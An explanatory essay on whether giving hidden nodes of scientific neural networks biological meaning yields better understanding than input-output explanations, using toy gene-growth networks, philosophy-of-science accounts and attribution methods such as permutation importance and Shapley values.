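# Do meaningful hidden nodes in scientific neural networks aid understanding more than input-output explanations?

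## What does it mean to explain a scientific neural network from the inside or from the outside?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Scientists fit such networks to many kinds of measurements. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) lists particle tracking at CERN and the prediction of protein structure among the successes of machine learning in science. But besides good predictions, scientists usually want to know how the thing they measured works, and a list of several million tuned numbers does not make that clear.

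Some researchers explain a scientific neural network from the inside, by giving its internal parts a scientific meaning and basing the explanation on those parts. Others explain it from the outside, by describing only how its output depends on its inputs. They disagree about which approach gives better understanding, and the disagreement is easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

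### The parts of a network

Suppose a cell's growth depends on two processes, $a$ and $b$. Two genes with activities $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute to process $a$, and two others with activities $x_3$ and $x_4$ contribute to process $b$, with $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_3 + x_4$. Growth is $a \times b$, so the cell stops growing if either process stops.

A network that predicts growth takes the four gene activities as its inputs. Hidden nodes sit between the inputs and the output, and the network computes their values rather than receiving them as data. Each hidden node multiplies every input by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Network A has two hidden nodes and outputs the product of their values. The first node has weights 1, 1, 0, 0, so its value is $a$, and the second has weights 0, 0, 1, 1, so its value is $b$. For gene activities of 1, 2, 1 and 1, the hidden nodes have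 values 3 and 2, and the output is 6.

Working networks are larger, and most of them pass each weighted sum through a fixed nonlinear function before handing it on to the next layer. Nobody sets the weights by hand either. Training starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the measured outcomes, and shifts the weights a little at a time in the direction that shrinks the error. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, write down about the simplest version there is. One table of weights $W_1$ turns the inputs $x$ into hidden values, a second table $W_2$ turns the hidden values into the output $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, and training minimises the mean squared error over $P$ examples:

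$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2P}\sum_{n=1}^{P} \lVert \hat{y}_n - y_n \rVert^2$$

The hidden values do not appear in this error as targets. Any hidden values will do, as long as the output comes out right.

A neural network is "scientific" because of how it is used, not how it is designed. It has been fitted to data about a phenomenon, which is a process in the world that people want to understand. A network of the same design in a spam filter isn't scientific in this sense, because it only has to sort email.

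### The model and the phenomenon

Understanding a network and understanding the phenomenon behind its data are separate goals, though people often confuse them. Freiesleben and colleagues call the first model audit and the second scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or a legal or ethical standard. A scientist drawing inferences has to trust the model, because she hopes to learn something new from it. She needs the audit first, but passing it does not by itself establish anything about nature.

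The two goals can call for different answers even for the same model and data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed two versions of attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to an output. The version that breaks the correlations among inputs gave body mass index a score of zero, which is correct about the model because the model ignores it. The version that respects those correlations gave it a nonzero score, because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model does use.

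A rejected loan applicant needs the first version, because he wants the bank's formula explained. A biologist may prefer the second. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found that the second version's scores, which respect correlations between genes, recovered more of the 40. The models were linear and the drug response was artificial, so the experiment does not show how well any score works on a neural network in a real laboratory. It does show that whether an explanation is right depends on what it is meant to explain. The second version does not establish causes, so credit for body mass index does not mean that losing weight prolongs life.

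Explanations from the inside need the same care. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, as producing causal, falsifiable, "model-level" explanations of them. Even a flawless explanation of this kind therefore explains the network, and the biologist still has to find out whether it applies to the cell, because the network may reach accurate predictions through a process that the cell does not use.

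### How a hidden node gets a meaning

A node's meaning is the real-world entity or quantity that people take it to stand for. In network A, one hidden node stands for process $a$. A scientist could reach this interpretation in three ways.

She could give a hidden node a meaning before training. If a database lists genes 1 and 2 as members of process $a$, she can delete the connections from the other two genes to that node and name it "process $a$". Networks wired according to databases of known biological relations are called visible neural networks, and *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers that use them.

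If her laboratory can measure process $a$ directly in some cells, she could instead train the node to match the measurements, by adding a penalty to the error whenever the two differ. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks of this type, which first predict a set of concepts chosen by people and then predict the outcome from those concepts alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives a medical example. Detectors estimate whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows features such as streaks, and a second model uses these features to diagnose melanoma. A doctor who sees that a detector has got the streaks wrong can correct its value and watch the diagnosis change. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value, in the model or in the world, and observing what follows. *Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation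 if the raw image can also affect the diagnosis without passing through the concepts.

Or she could train an ordinary network and then search for a node whose value rises and falls with process $a$. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls this approach passive, and calls approaches that change the network's design or training active. The passive approach doesn't require building prior knowledge into the network, but it gives the interpreter a lot of freedom. Single nodes often respond to several unrelated things, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists telling a faithful interpretation from an artifact of "human-imposed narratives" among the field's main problems.

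Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations from the inside can fit one network. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three nodes each, on the rule "output 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1". They then tested each of its sub-networks on its own and found 85 that followed the rule perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its nodes as logic gates that agreed with the nodes' actual values. There were about 536 readings per sub-network on average, and 45,543 in all. When they varied the network's size and random starting weights, they found no network with exactly one such reading.

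These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem persists in large ones. They also grant that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may be content with any reading that works. A scientist has less reason to be content, because she hopes the reading also describes nature, and 45,543 readings, most of them incompatible with one another, cannot all do so.

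### Explaining the network as a single function

An input-output explanation avoids this difficulty because it leaves out the hidden nodes. It treats the whole network as one function and describes how the output depends on the inputs. For the imaginary cell, the explanation might be that one more unit of $x_1$ adds 2 units of growth when $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1, that genes 1 and 2 are interchangeable, and that growth is zero whenever genes 3 and 4 are both silent. A scientist can learn all of this by feeding inputs to the network and reading its outputs.

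Freiesleben and colleagues consider this the right level to work at because, in their view, a typical network represents the phenomenon only as a whole (holistic representation) and not part by part (elementwise representation).

### Two networks with one function

A second network for the same cell, B, also has two hidden nodes, but one computes the sum $s = a + b$ and the other the difference $d = a - b$. In terms of the genes, $s$ has the weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and $d$ has the weights 1, 1, −1, −1. The output is $(s^2 - d^2)/4$, which is the same function as $a \times b$ because $(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2 = 4ab$. For gene activities of 1, 2, 1 and 1, $s$ is 5, $d$ is 1, and the output is $(25 - 1)/4 = 6$, as before. B is the more conventional design because it squares each weighted sum and then adds the squares with fixed weights, whereas A has to multiply its hidden nodes at the output.

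No test that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish A from B. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should therefore receive identical attributions, a requirement it calls implementation invariance. Two popular methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate this requirement. They pass credit backwards through the hidden layers and can score the inputs of two equivalent networks differently. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes the same criticism of a method that detects interactions between inputs from a network's first layer. Such scores depend partly on the network's internals, even though they look like input-output explanations.

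The two networks come apart as soon as somebody reaches in and sets a hidden node.

| What someone does | Growth of the cell | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves gene activities at 1, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Raises $x_1$ from 1 to 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sets $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks process $a$ in the cell; sets $a$ to 0 in A, or $s$ to 0 in B | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The −0.25 corresponds to nothing that could happen in the cell. With $s$ at 0 and $d$ still at 1, $a$ would have to be 0.5 and $b$ −0.5, and a process cannot run at a negative rate. Network B can still simulate blocking process $a$, but only if someone sets $s$ to 2 and $d$ to −2 together. No single node represents $a$, which is half the sum of $s$ and $d$, and a scientist would have to know about process $a$ already to look for that combination.

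The third row supports input-output explanations. Silencing genes 1 and 2 has the same effect as blocking process $a$, and both networks predict that effect correctly without anyone inspecting their hidden nodes. So a scientist can use an input-output explanation to predict the result of blocking a process, provided that they know which inputs feed the process and that those inputs affect growth in no other way. If gene 1 also fed process $b$, silencing it would no longer imitate blocking process $a$.

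### What inputs and outputs leave open

The pair A and B illustrates a very general fact, that a network can change internally while its function stays the same. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) lists such changes, including reordering the nodes, rescaling the weights and flipping their signs. In the linear networks studied by Braun and colleagues, one can transform the hidden values by any invertible matrix $Q$ and cancel the change in the next layer with $Q^{-1}$. For a network that sorts items into a hierarchy, they choose weights so that the items' hidden values, plotted as points, outline an elephant while the outputs stay correct.

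Training does not have to produce an elephant. Braun and colleagues also prove that if the solution must keep its weights as small as possible, the data fix the hidden values except for a rotation or reflection, and they find that networks which tolerate random noise in their weights have similarly little freedom. This restriction would not help the biologist here, because the step from $(a, b)$ to $(s, d)$ is itself a reflection, apart from a constant factor.

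Ordinary training produces such differences too. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) trained 30 networks to report whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To see which hidden nodes carried the answer, they replaced the values of some nodes with values from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. Two nodes were enough in ten networks, while nineteen networks required three and one required four. They also built two systems with identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay and proved that no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials.

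A scientist can establish what the network does by recording inside it, but to learn whether the *cell* computes with $a$ and $b$, she has to measure or block something inside the cell.

### A wrong name costs no accuracy

Suppose someone mislabels node $s$ in network B as "process $a$". The predictions stay perfect because the label isn't part of the computation, so anyone who checks only the predictions won't notice the mistake.

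Wiring the network from a database prevents this error, because a node connected only to genes 1 and 2 cannot compute $s$, but it does not fully determine what each node means. If training turned the two nodes into $-a$ and $-b$, their product would still be $a \times b$, but a high value on the node named "process $a$" would mean that the process is nearly idle. Training nodes on labelled concepts can fail in other ways. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input drove the concept nodes and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

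If a scientist knew that she had network A, and that its nodes matched the cell, she could learn something from the inside that no list of input-output facts contains. If she had network B and the wrong labels, she would be better off never having looked inside. In practice she has a trained network, a set of names and a good accuracy score, and she can't tell from these which situation she is in. Are the names on the hidden nodes of real scientific networks right often enough, and helpful enough when they are right, to give people a better understanding of the phenomenon than an input-output explanation would?

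## Does scientific understanding need a model whose parts have meaning?

Philosophers of science define understanding in several ways, and whether correct names on hidden nodes give a scientist more of it depends partly on the definition. The definitions give different answers for the imaginary cell, whose growth is the product of two processes, $a$ and $b$.

### Three accounts of understanding

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), links explanation to answering questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Someone who can explain the cell's growth can work out how it would change if an experimenter doubled the activity of gene 1 or silenced gene 3. Woodward means changes made by intervention. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, so the barometer does not explain the storm.

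An input-output explanation can meet this standard for questions about the inputs. A scientist who knows that growth equals $(x_1 + x_2)(x_3 + x_4)$ can answer every what-if question about the four genes without knowing about $a$ and $b$. But to answer questions about blocking process $a$, she needs to know which genes feed into it.

The formula also has to describe causes, which is a harder condition to meet. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a network trained on observations learns only which outcomes go with which inputs. If some nutrient raises both gene 1 and growth, the network may predict growth from gene 1 even though switching gene 1 on would not increase growth. They list exceptions, for instance when the inputs are causally independent of one another and do cause the outcome, or when the training data include the results of interventions and the training method uses them.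 Naming the hidden nodes doesn't solve this problem, because a node that adds up genes 1 and 2 is subject to the same confusion of cause and correlation as the genes themselves.

Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) treats the scientist's skill as central to understanding. Scientists need a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning that they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt also requires the explanation to fit the evidence, so a feeling of ease is not enough.

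With four genes, meaningful hidden nodes hardly help with this, because anyone who can read the formula sees two groups and sees that growth needs both. With 5,000 genes and a list of 5,000 attributions, nobody can see consequences at a glance. Sorting the genes under the names of 50 pathways might make this possible again, as might a few well-chosen graphs of how the output depends on the inputs. De Regt's account therefore doesn't require meaningful hidden nodes, though it suggests a way they could help people.

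In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver sets a stricter standard. He holds that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts of the mechanism behind it, what those parts do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. To show that something is a working part of the mechanism, they change it and check that the mechanism's behaviour changes, and they also activate the whole mechanism and check that the part changes. The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 reproduce the nerve impulse very accurately, but Craver argues that the equations did not explain how the nerve's membrane lets currents through, because biologists had yet to discover the ion channels that do it.

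An input-output explanation cannot meet Craver's standard on its own, since it leaves out whatever lies between the genes and growth. But the standard applies to the explanation, not the network. A biologist could use an ordinary network to find out which genes matter, then work out the processes through experiments and arrive at a mechanism that no hidden node represented. Meaningful hidden nodes would speed up this work by giving her candidates for the mechanism's parts.

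### The argument for questioning the whole network

Freiesleben and colleagues base their case for questioning the whole network on the strictest form of elementwise representation, in which every variable, relation and parameter of a model stands for a component, dependency or property of the phenomenon. In Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon, the variables stand for the two bodies, the equation between them stands for gravitational attraction, and the parameters stand for the masses and the gravitational constant. The argument then runs as follows:

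1. If every part of a model stands for something, scientists can draw conclusions about the phenomenon from the parts.
2. Trained networks generally do not have such parts.
3. Attempts to find meaning in the parts afterwards fail, because networks spread what they represent over many parts at once.
4. Scientists should therefore treat the network as representing the phenomenon only as a whole, and question it as a whole.

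Drawing conclusions from a model's parts also requires that the model predict well, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out. A linear model has readable parts but may still be wrong about a nonlinear phenomenon. (In their worked example on school grades, a neural network cuts the squared error from a linear model's 16.0 to 8.9, although the linear model had only one input and the network had all of them.) It also matters how the parts got their meaning. The builder of a traditional model chooses what each part stands for and keeps it fixed. In a visible neural network, the builder chooses the names and the wiring, but training sets the weights, so a node can end up representing something other than what it was named for.

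This definition is so strict that one meaningless part is enough for a model to fail it, so it is easy to accept that trained networks generally do. Even a straight line fitted to data fails, because its noise term stands in for everything the line leaves unexplained. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2024 version of their paper and call full elementwise representation an extreme case. The earlier version describes a continuum and mentions the wave function in physics as an element of a successful theory that is difficult or impossible to interpret.

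Networks with named nodes belong somewhere in the middle of this continuum. If someone doubles the weights leading into the first node of network A, which computes $a$ and $b$, and halves the node's output to compensate, the function stays the same. The node still rises and falls with process $a$, but the size of its weights no longer has a specific meaning. This network fails the strict definition, but a biologist could still learn about process $a$ from it. The second premise therefore rules out very little that matters to her.

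One argument for the premise is also weaker than it looks. In 2022 Freiesleben and colleagues argued that a high weight is hard or impossible to interpret because it can raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network. But the 2024 version allows a part's meaning to depend on the rest of the model being fixed, and training fixes the rest. Their better argument is that people choose the number of layers and the activation functions because these predict well, with little regard for the phenomenon.

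### Does the argument reach networks designed to have meaningful parts?

The claim that nobody can restore meaning to the parts rests on how people usually train networks. Ordinary training does nothing to make a node stand for one thing. Dropout, a popular technique, works against it by switching off random nodes during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. When researchers change a node that does respond to something recognisable, the output generally does not change as it would if the node represented that thing. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that analysing single elements is "a hopeless enterprise".

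They limit this conclusion to networks "that do not enforce" elementwise representation. Visible neural networks enforce some of it, as do networks with a penalty that pulls a node towards a laboratory measurement. The premise therefore doesn't apply to these networks and, as it stands, can't show that their nodes lack meaning.

Designing a network's nodes to have particular meanings does not guarantee that they have them, and some methods constrain the nodes more than others. When the wiring comes from a database, training can still flip a node's sign or mix its genes in the wrong proportions. A penalty based on measurements rules out more of these errors, but only under conditions similar to those in which the measurements were taken. How tightly a node must be constrained for its label to be accurate is an empirical question, and the argument from ordinary networks cannot settle it.

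The argument also does not fully justify the word "hopeless" for ordinary networks. Network B computes the sum $s$ and the difference $d$ of the two processes, and these two nodes together still give the exact value of $a$. Spreading a quantity over several nodes hides it from someone who inspects one node at a time, but need not destroy it. Freiesleben and colleagues note an exception among networks that generate pictures, where researchers have linked changes to hidden elements with changes to the corresponding things in the picture. They add that most of the research concerns images, where people may find nested concepts easier to identify, and it is unclear how much of it carries over to genes or rivers.

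Someone who accepts all the premises could still build a model with meaningful parts from the start instead of analysing the whole network. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that this would be great if it always worked. But they object that for many problems scientists lack the background knowledge or the phenomenon is too complex, and that a readable model that predicts badly is no solution. Their case is therefore strongest when scientists have little background knowledge, which is not quite the position of a laboratory with a good pathway database. They also describe cases where a simulator has meaningful parameters and a neural network only helps to estimate their values from data. The network then needs no meaningful parts, because the simulator has them.

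Freiesleben and colleagues' positive case for reading the whole network is sound but limited. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the average outcome $Y$ for given inputs $X$. That average is a property of the phenomenon, whatever happens inside the network, and they base their tools for reading a whole network, which they call property descriptors, on it. But the average concerns only the inputs and the outcome, so it can't show what the cell does in between.

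### Representation without separable parts

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also holds that networks represent their targets, but not piece by piece. He ranks scientific models by how many of their parts scientists can interpret. Linear regression sits near the fine-grained end. Lattice gas automata, which physicists have used to simulate flowing liquids, sit far from it. In these models, time advances in discrete steps and everything happens on a flat grid of points. The grid reproduces large-scale flow, but a physicist who took it for a detailed picture of a liquid would draw false conclusions about what liquids are made of. Duede groups trained networks with lattice gas automata because their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but nobody has given a good reason to believe that their hidden nodes do.

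One study Duede criticizes examines a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material. The researchers reported that the first hidden layer groups chemical elements by their position in the periodic table, and that later layers reflect interactions between elements. They inferred that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede replies that this inference assumes what it should prove. Each layer transforms the layer before it, and some information about the elements may survive, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard retains information about the orchard but is still a photograph of a painting.

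This objection is about evidence, so better evidence could answer it. Duede himself says that the opacity of networks does not show that they lack finer representations. Suppose someone altered the values that supposedly encode an element's place in the periodic table, and the predicted energies changed as chemistry requires. That result would support the claim about the first layer in a way that a picture of groupings cannot.

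Duede's second argument concerns networks in which every node helps represent everything. Adding one training example to such a network, or training it a second time, would change what each node contributes, so a node's meaning would depend on the particular training run. Scientists can test this with replicate networks, which have the same design and data but start from different random weights. In an ordinary network, there is no reason to expect node 17 to resemble node 17 of a replicate. In a visible neural network, the wiring determines which genes reach each named node, so if a node's name is accurate, its values should agree across replicates. If they don't, Duede's argument applies to visible networks too. Agreement wouldn't prove that the name is right, since the same error could occur in every run.

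Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that neural networks lack the conceptual content of ordinary models because of how scientists use their parts. Someone who writes down a model of an oscillating system uses its terms to stand for properties of that system, but researchers don't use a network's weights this way. Boge allows that the network's whole function might represent something, but only in "a rather limited sense". His reason doesn't apply to the named nodes of a visible neural network, because its makers do use them to stand for pathways. But naming a node after a pathway doesn't ensure that it behaves like that pathway, as the mislabelled node in network B showed.

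Boge also raises a difficulty that neither kind of explanation handles well. He argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function like a concept in some circumstances and fail to in others. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language, and researchers use his name for the problem of networks that succeed by exploiting quirks of their data. Boge describes the opposite case, an "Actually Smart Hans", which succeeds because it has picked up a real regularity for which humans do not yet have a concept. A database can supply names only for what biologists already know, so such a regularity would have to be represented in nodes named after something else. An input-output explanation might show that certain genes matter together, but the scientist would still have to invent the concept that makes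 sense of them.

### The link between model and world

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that a model can be useful without resembling its target part by part. She compares networks with toy models, which scientists deliberately keep extremely simple. In 1971 Thomas Schelling moved pieces around a checkerboard, relocating any piece with too few neighbours of its own kind, and the board ended up segregated. The checkerboard is unlike any real city, since moving costs nothing and there is no institutional racism, but it still supports the true claim that even a weak preference for neighbours of one's own kind makes a city susceptible to segregation. The scientist needs a key for translating facts about the model into claims about the world.

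For a network, the translation takes two steps. An interpretability method first turns the weights into a list of the features that mattered, and the scientist then turns those features into a claim about the phenomenon. For example, if certain pigmentation led a network to classify a mole as melanoma, the claim is that such pigmentation may be a sign of melanoma. Sullivan therefore answers Boge that the low-level parts of a network need not represent anything, as long as scientists can translate the high-level facts.

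Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by weak evidence connecting a network to the phenomenon, rather than by the network's opacity. She calls this link uncertainty, and developed the idea in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises the related distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. A how-possibly explanation shows how something could come about, as Schelling's board does for segregation. A how-actually explanation of segregation would require evidence that the same process operates in real cities. Sullivan places most networks in science at the how-possibly stage.

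Link uncertainty affects both input-output explanations and named nodes, but named nodes require more evidence. One experiment can test the claim that gene 1 raises growth. That the effect runs through process $a$ is a further claim, and a network with several hundred named nodes involves several hundred such claims, each of which could be wrong and needs its own evidence. But each name also suggests something to measure or block, so if the network passes these tests, the evidence supports more of its links to the phenomenon than an input-output explanation would have.

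Sullivan proposes that networks do not give understanding when their idealisations (their deliberate or accidental departures from reality) fail, but she leaves a full account of such failure to later work. Until someone provides that account, a scientist with a trained network and a list of important features has no criterion for telling a harmless departure from one that prevents understanding.

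### What theory adds to the design

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, doubts the comparison between neural networks and toy models because people reason with them differently. A social scientist using Schelling's model thinks of the pieces as residents and draws conclusions about residents from the pieces. With a generic network, whose standard design isn't based on any theory about the phenomenon, she just reads off a prediction.

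Kieval makes the difference precise with five requirements that Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord set out in 2022 for conclusions from a model to count as justified. Scientists must be able to derive the conclusion from the model, interpret the model's elements using what they know about the target, show that this interpretation bears on their question, and justify their measurements. The fifth requirement is that no facts defeat the conclusion. Kieval concludes that users of generic networks do not meet all five requirements, because they derive predictions, choose inputs sensibly and justify measurements but do not interpret the network's elements.

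Kieval thinks that theory can partly close the gap through the design of the network. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's network for predicting protein structure, has constraints that push its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. When such a constraint fits the phenomenon, scientists have some reason to believe that what the network has learned follows real structure, even though they still can't tell what its hidden nodes contain. Later evidence may overturn that belief. Kieval calls this indirect characterization.

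His argument supports building theory into networks more than it supports interpreting their individual nodes. People who build visible neural networks usually want to claim that a particular node's value reflects the activity of a particular pathway, and a general reason to trust the network doesn't justify that claim. It does apply to the wiring as a whole, which scientists can test with a random-wiring control, a network with the same number of connections placed at random. If the two networks do equally well on new kinds of data, the biological wiring is not what makes the visible network reliable.

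Kieval also doubts that methods for finding meaning after training can fill the gap. One such method is the probe, a simple model that researchers train to read a known quantity from a network's hidden activity. A probe could recover $a$ from network B, but that would be a fact about B, not the cell. He sets aside networks that model the brain, whose layers researchers compare directly with its stages of processing. So his doubts about generic networks don't automatically apply to a network that models a neural circuit.

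### Understanding in fragments

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) asks what the network understands, rather than what the scientist understands with its help. On his deliberately undemanding definition, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target, the model follows the property without memorising it, "bridge principles" connect the model's terms to the target's, and the system can derive the property from the model.

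He makes the difference from memorising precise by counting bits. Let $L(D)$ be the length of the shortest plain listing of the data $D$, $L(H)$ the length of a hypothesis $H$, and $L(D \mid H)$ the length of whatever remains to be listed once the hypothesis is known. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

For a million measured cells, the growth formula plus a list of small deviations is much shorter than a million separate entries. A network that has only stored the entries has not compressed them. Freeborn adds that compression is necessary but not sufficient, because a network can compress its data by relying on a coincidence, such as a background that happens to appear with one kind of image.

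Network B passes all of Freeborn's tests. Its model of growth is compact and correct, and the bridge principles $a = (s + d)/2$ and $b = (s - d)/2$ exist. But a scientist who doesn't know these equations doesn't benefit from them. So a network can understand the cell in Freeborn's sense even if the scientist who owns it doesn't.

Freeborn suspects that most trained networks are in a similar or worse state, and he calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. On this hypothesis, their internal variables do not match the natural variables of the target, and their competence comes from many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. Many common networks do compute in local pieces. They replace every negative value in a hidden layer with zero, which divides the possible inputs into regions. Within region $k$ the whole network reduces to a linear formula, $f(x) = A_k x +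 b_k$, with different numbers in different regions. This patchwork does not prove that a network's understanding is fractured, since short straight pieces can also closely follow a smooth, simple curve.

If the hypothesis holds for scientific networks, a single name may not fit a node, because the node might follow process $a$ in one region and something else in the next. A single summary of how the output depends on the inputs could also mislead, because it would average over regions that obey different rules. A scientist would do better to explain one region at a time, whether by interpreting hidden nodes or by relating inputs to outputs.

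### A defence of explanations made after training

Oh defends explanations built after a network is trained, whether they describe its hidden nodes or only its inputs and outputs. Critics object that these explanations only approximate the network. Oh replies that scientists care about the phenomenon, and that the network is itself an approximation of it. An explanation can miss details of the network and still lead to a true hypothesis about the world, as long as scientists state its limits and test the hypothesis. Traditional science uses simplified models in much the same way.

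He supports this with a comparison to human experts. In studies he cites, what experts attend to often differs from the reasons they report, and people trust their judgment anyway because it has a good record. The comparison supports trusting the network's predictions, but it is more a reason for caution about its explanations, since a chess master can play well and still teach badly by misreporting his reasons.

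Oh also restricts his defence to methods that do better than assigning importance at random, and he cites a 2024 study in which many popular methods failed to do so. The restriction is reasonable, but a scientist who wants to use a particular method still has to find out whether it meets this standard. A shuffled-outcome control can help, in which she trains a second network on data whose outcomes she has randomly reassigned. If the two networks' attributions or node importance scores look much alike, she has no reason to base a hypothesis on them.

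### What evidence could settle

No experiment could settle some of these disagreements. Suppose that a formula perfectly predicted the cell's growth for every combination of gene activities, including those an experimenter had imposed. On Woodward's account, a scientist with this formula could explain growth in terms of the genes, but on Craver's she would still have to find out what in the cell adds up the activities of genes 1 and 2. Both sides could accept all the same measurements. Similarly, Freiesleben and colleagues are content to say that a whole function represents a phenomenon, while Kieval worries that using "represents" so broadly would make the word trivial. No result about a network would change either view. Freeborn says that he is proposing a definition of understanding, not reporting a discovery about it.

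Other disagreements concern facts. To test whether enforcement gives nodes the meanings on their labels, researchers can measure the named process in real cells and compare it with the node. They can then block the process in the cell and the node in the network, and compare the effects. A shuffled-name control, an explanation in which the hidden nodes' names are swapped at random, can help test whether names make a model more intelligible to people in de Regt's sense. If readers given the swapped names foresee the model's consequences as well as readers given the real ones, the names were not helping.

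Experiments that change a cell in ways the network's inputs cannot imitate matter on all three accounts of understanding. Suppose that gene 1 feeds both processes and a new drug blocks only process $a$. Silencing genes cannot imitate the drug, so a network trained on gene activities alone has no input for it. To predict growth under the drug, a scientist needs a part of her model standing for process $a$ that she can set to zero. If setting a named node to zero predicted growth correctly in such cases, she could answer a new what-if question, foresee the drug's effect, and point to a probable part of the mechanism.

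## What can a scientist learn from inputs and outputs alone?

A scientist can treat a trained network as a single function, change its inputs and summarise how the output changes. The common summaries measure different things, and two of them can give conflicting results for the same input. Calculating them for small examples makes it easier to judge what they reveal about nature.

### Four ways to summarise a function

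Permutation importance measures how much worse a network predicts after someone scrambles one of its inputs. The scientist takes $n$ measured cells and records the network's average error. Then she shuffles the values of gene $j$ among the cells, so that each cell gets another cell's value for that gene and keeps its own values for the rest. If $\ell$ is the error on one cell and $\tilde{x}_i$ is cell $i$ with the shuffled value, the importance of gene $j$ is

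$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

She usually repeats the shuffle several times and averages the results. A large value means the network relies on the gene, but it doesn't show whether the gene raises or lowers growth.

Partial dependence does show the direction. The scientist sets gene $j$ to some value $v$ in every cell, leaves the other inputs $X_{-j}$ as measured, and averages the outputs:

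$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(v, X_{-j})\big].$$

Repeating this for many values of $v$ gives a curve. For the imaginary cell whose growth is $(x_1 + x_2)(x_3 + x_4)$, if the other three genes vary independently around an average of 1, the curve for gene 1 is $2(v + 1)$, a straight line with a slope of 2. This average hides the fact that gene 1 has no effect in a cell whose genes 3 and 4 are both silent. A separate curve for each cell would show this.

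Both methods can create cells that don't exist in nature, for example one with a very active gene 1 and a silent gene 2 when the two genes always work together. Their conditional versions avoid this. Conditional permutation importance shuffles a gene only among cells whose other inputs are alike. Conditional partial dependence averages only over cells in which gene $j$ really has the value $v$:

$$\mathrm{cPD}_j(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_j = v\big].$$

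If gene 1 and gene 3 tend to be active in the same cells, the conditional curve for gene 1 includes part of gene 3's effect.

Shapley values explain a single prediction. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the output that the scientist expects when she knows only the inputs in the set $S$. She reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes this expectation, and averages over all possible orders. For $M$ inputs, this gives input $j$ the attribution

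$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The ordinary version draws the unknown inputs from the data regardless of the known ones, while the conditional version draws them from cases that match the known ones. The scientist can also replace the unknown inputs with a fixed baseline. If the baseline is a cell with all genes silent, and the cell of interest has gene activities of 1, 2, 1 and 1, the four genes get scores of 1, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to the cell's growth of 6.

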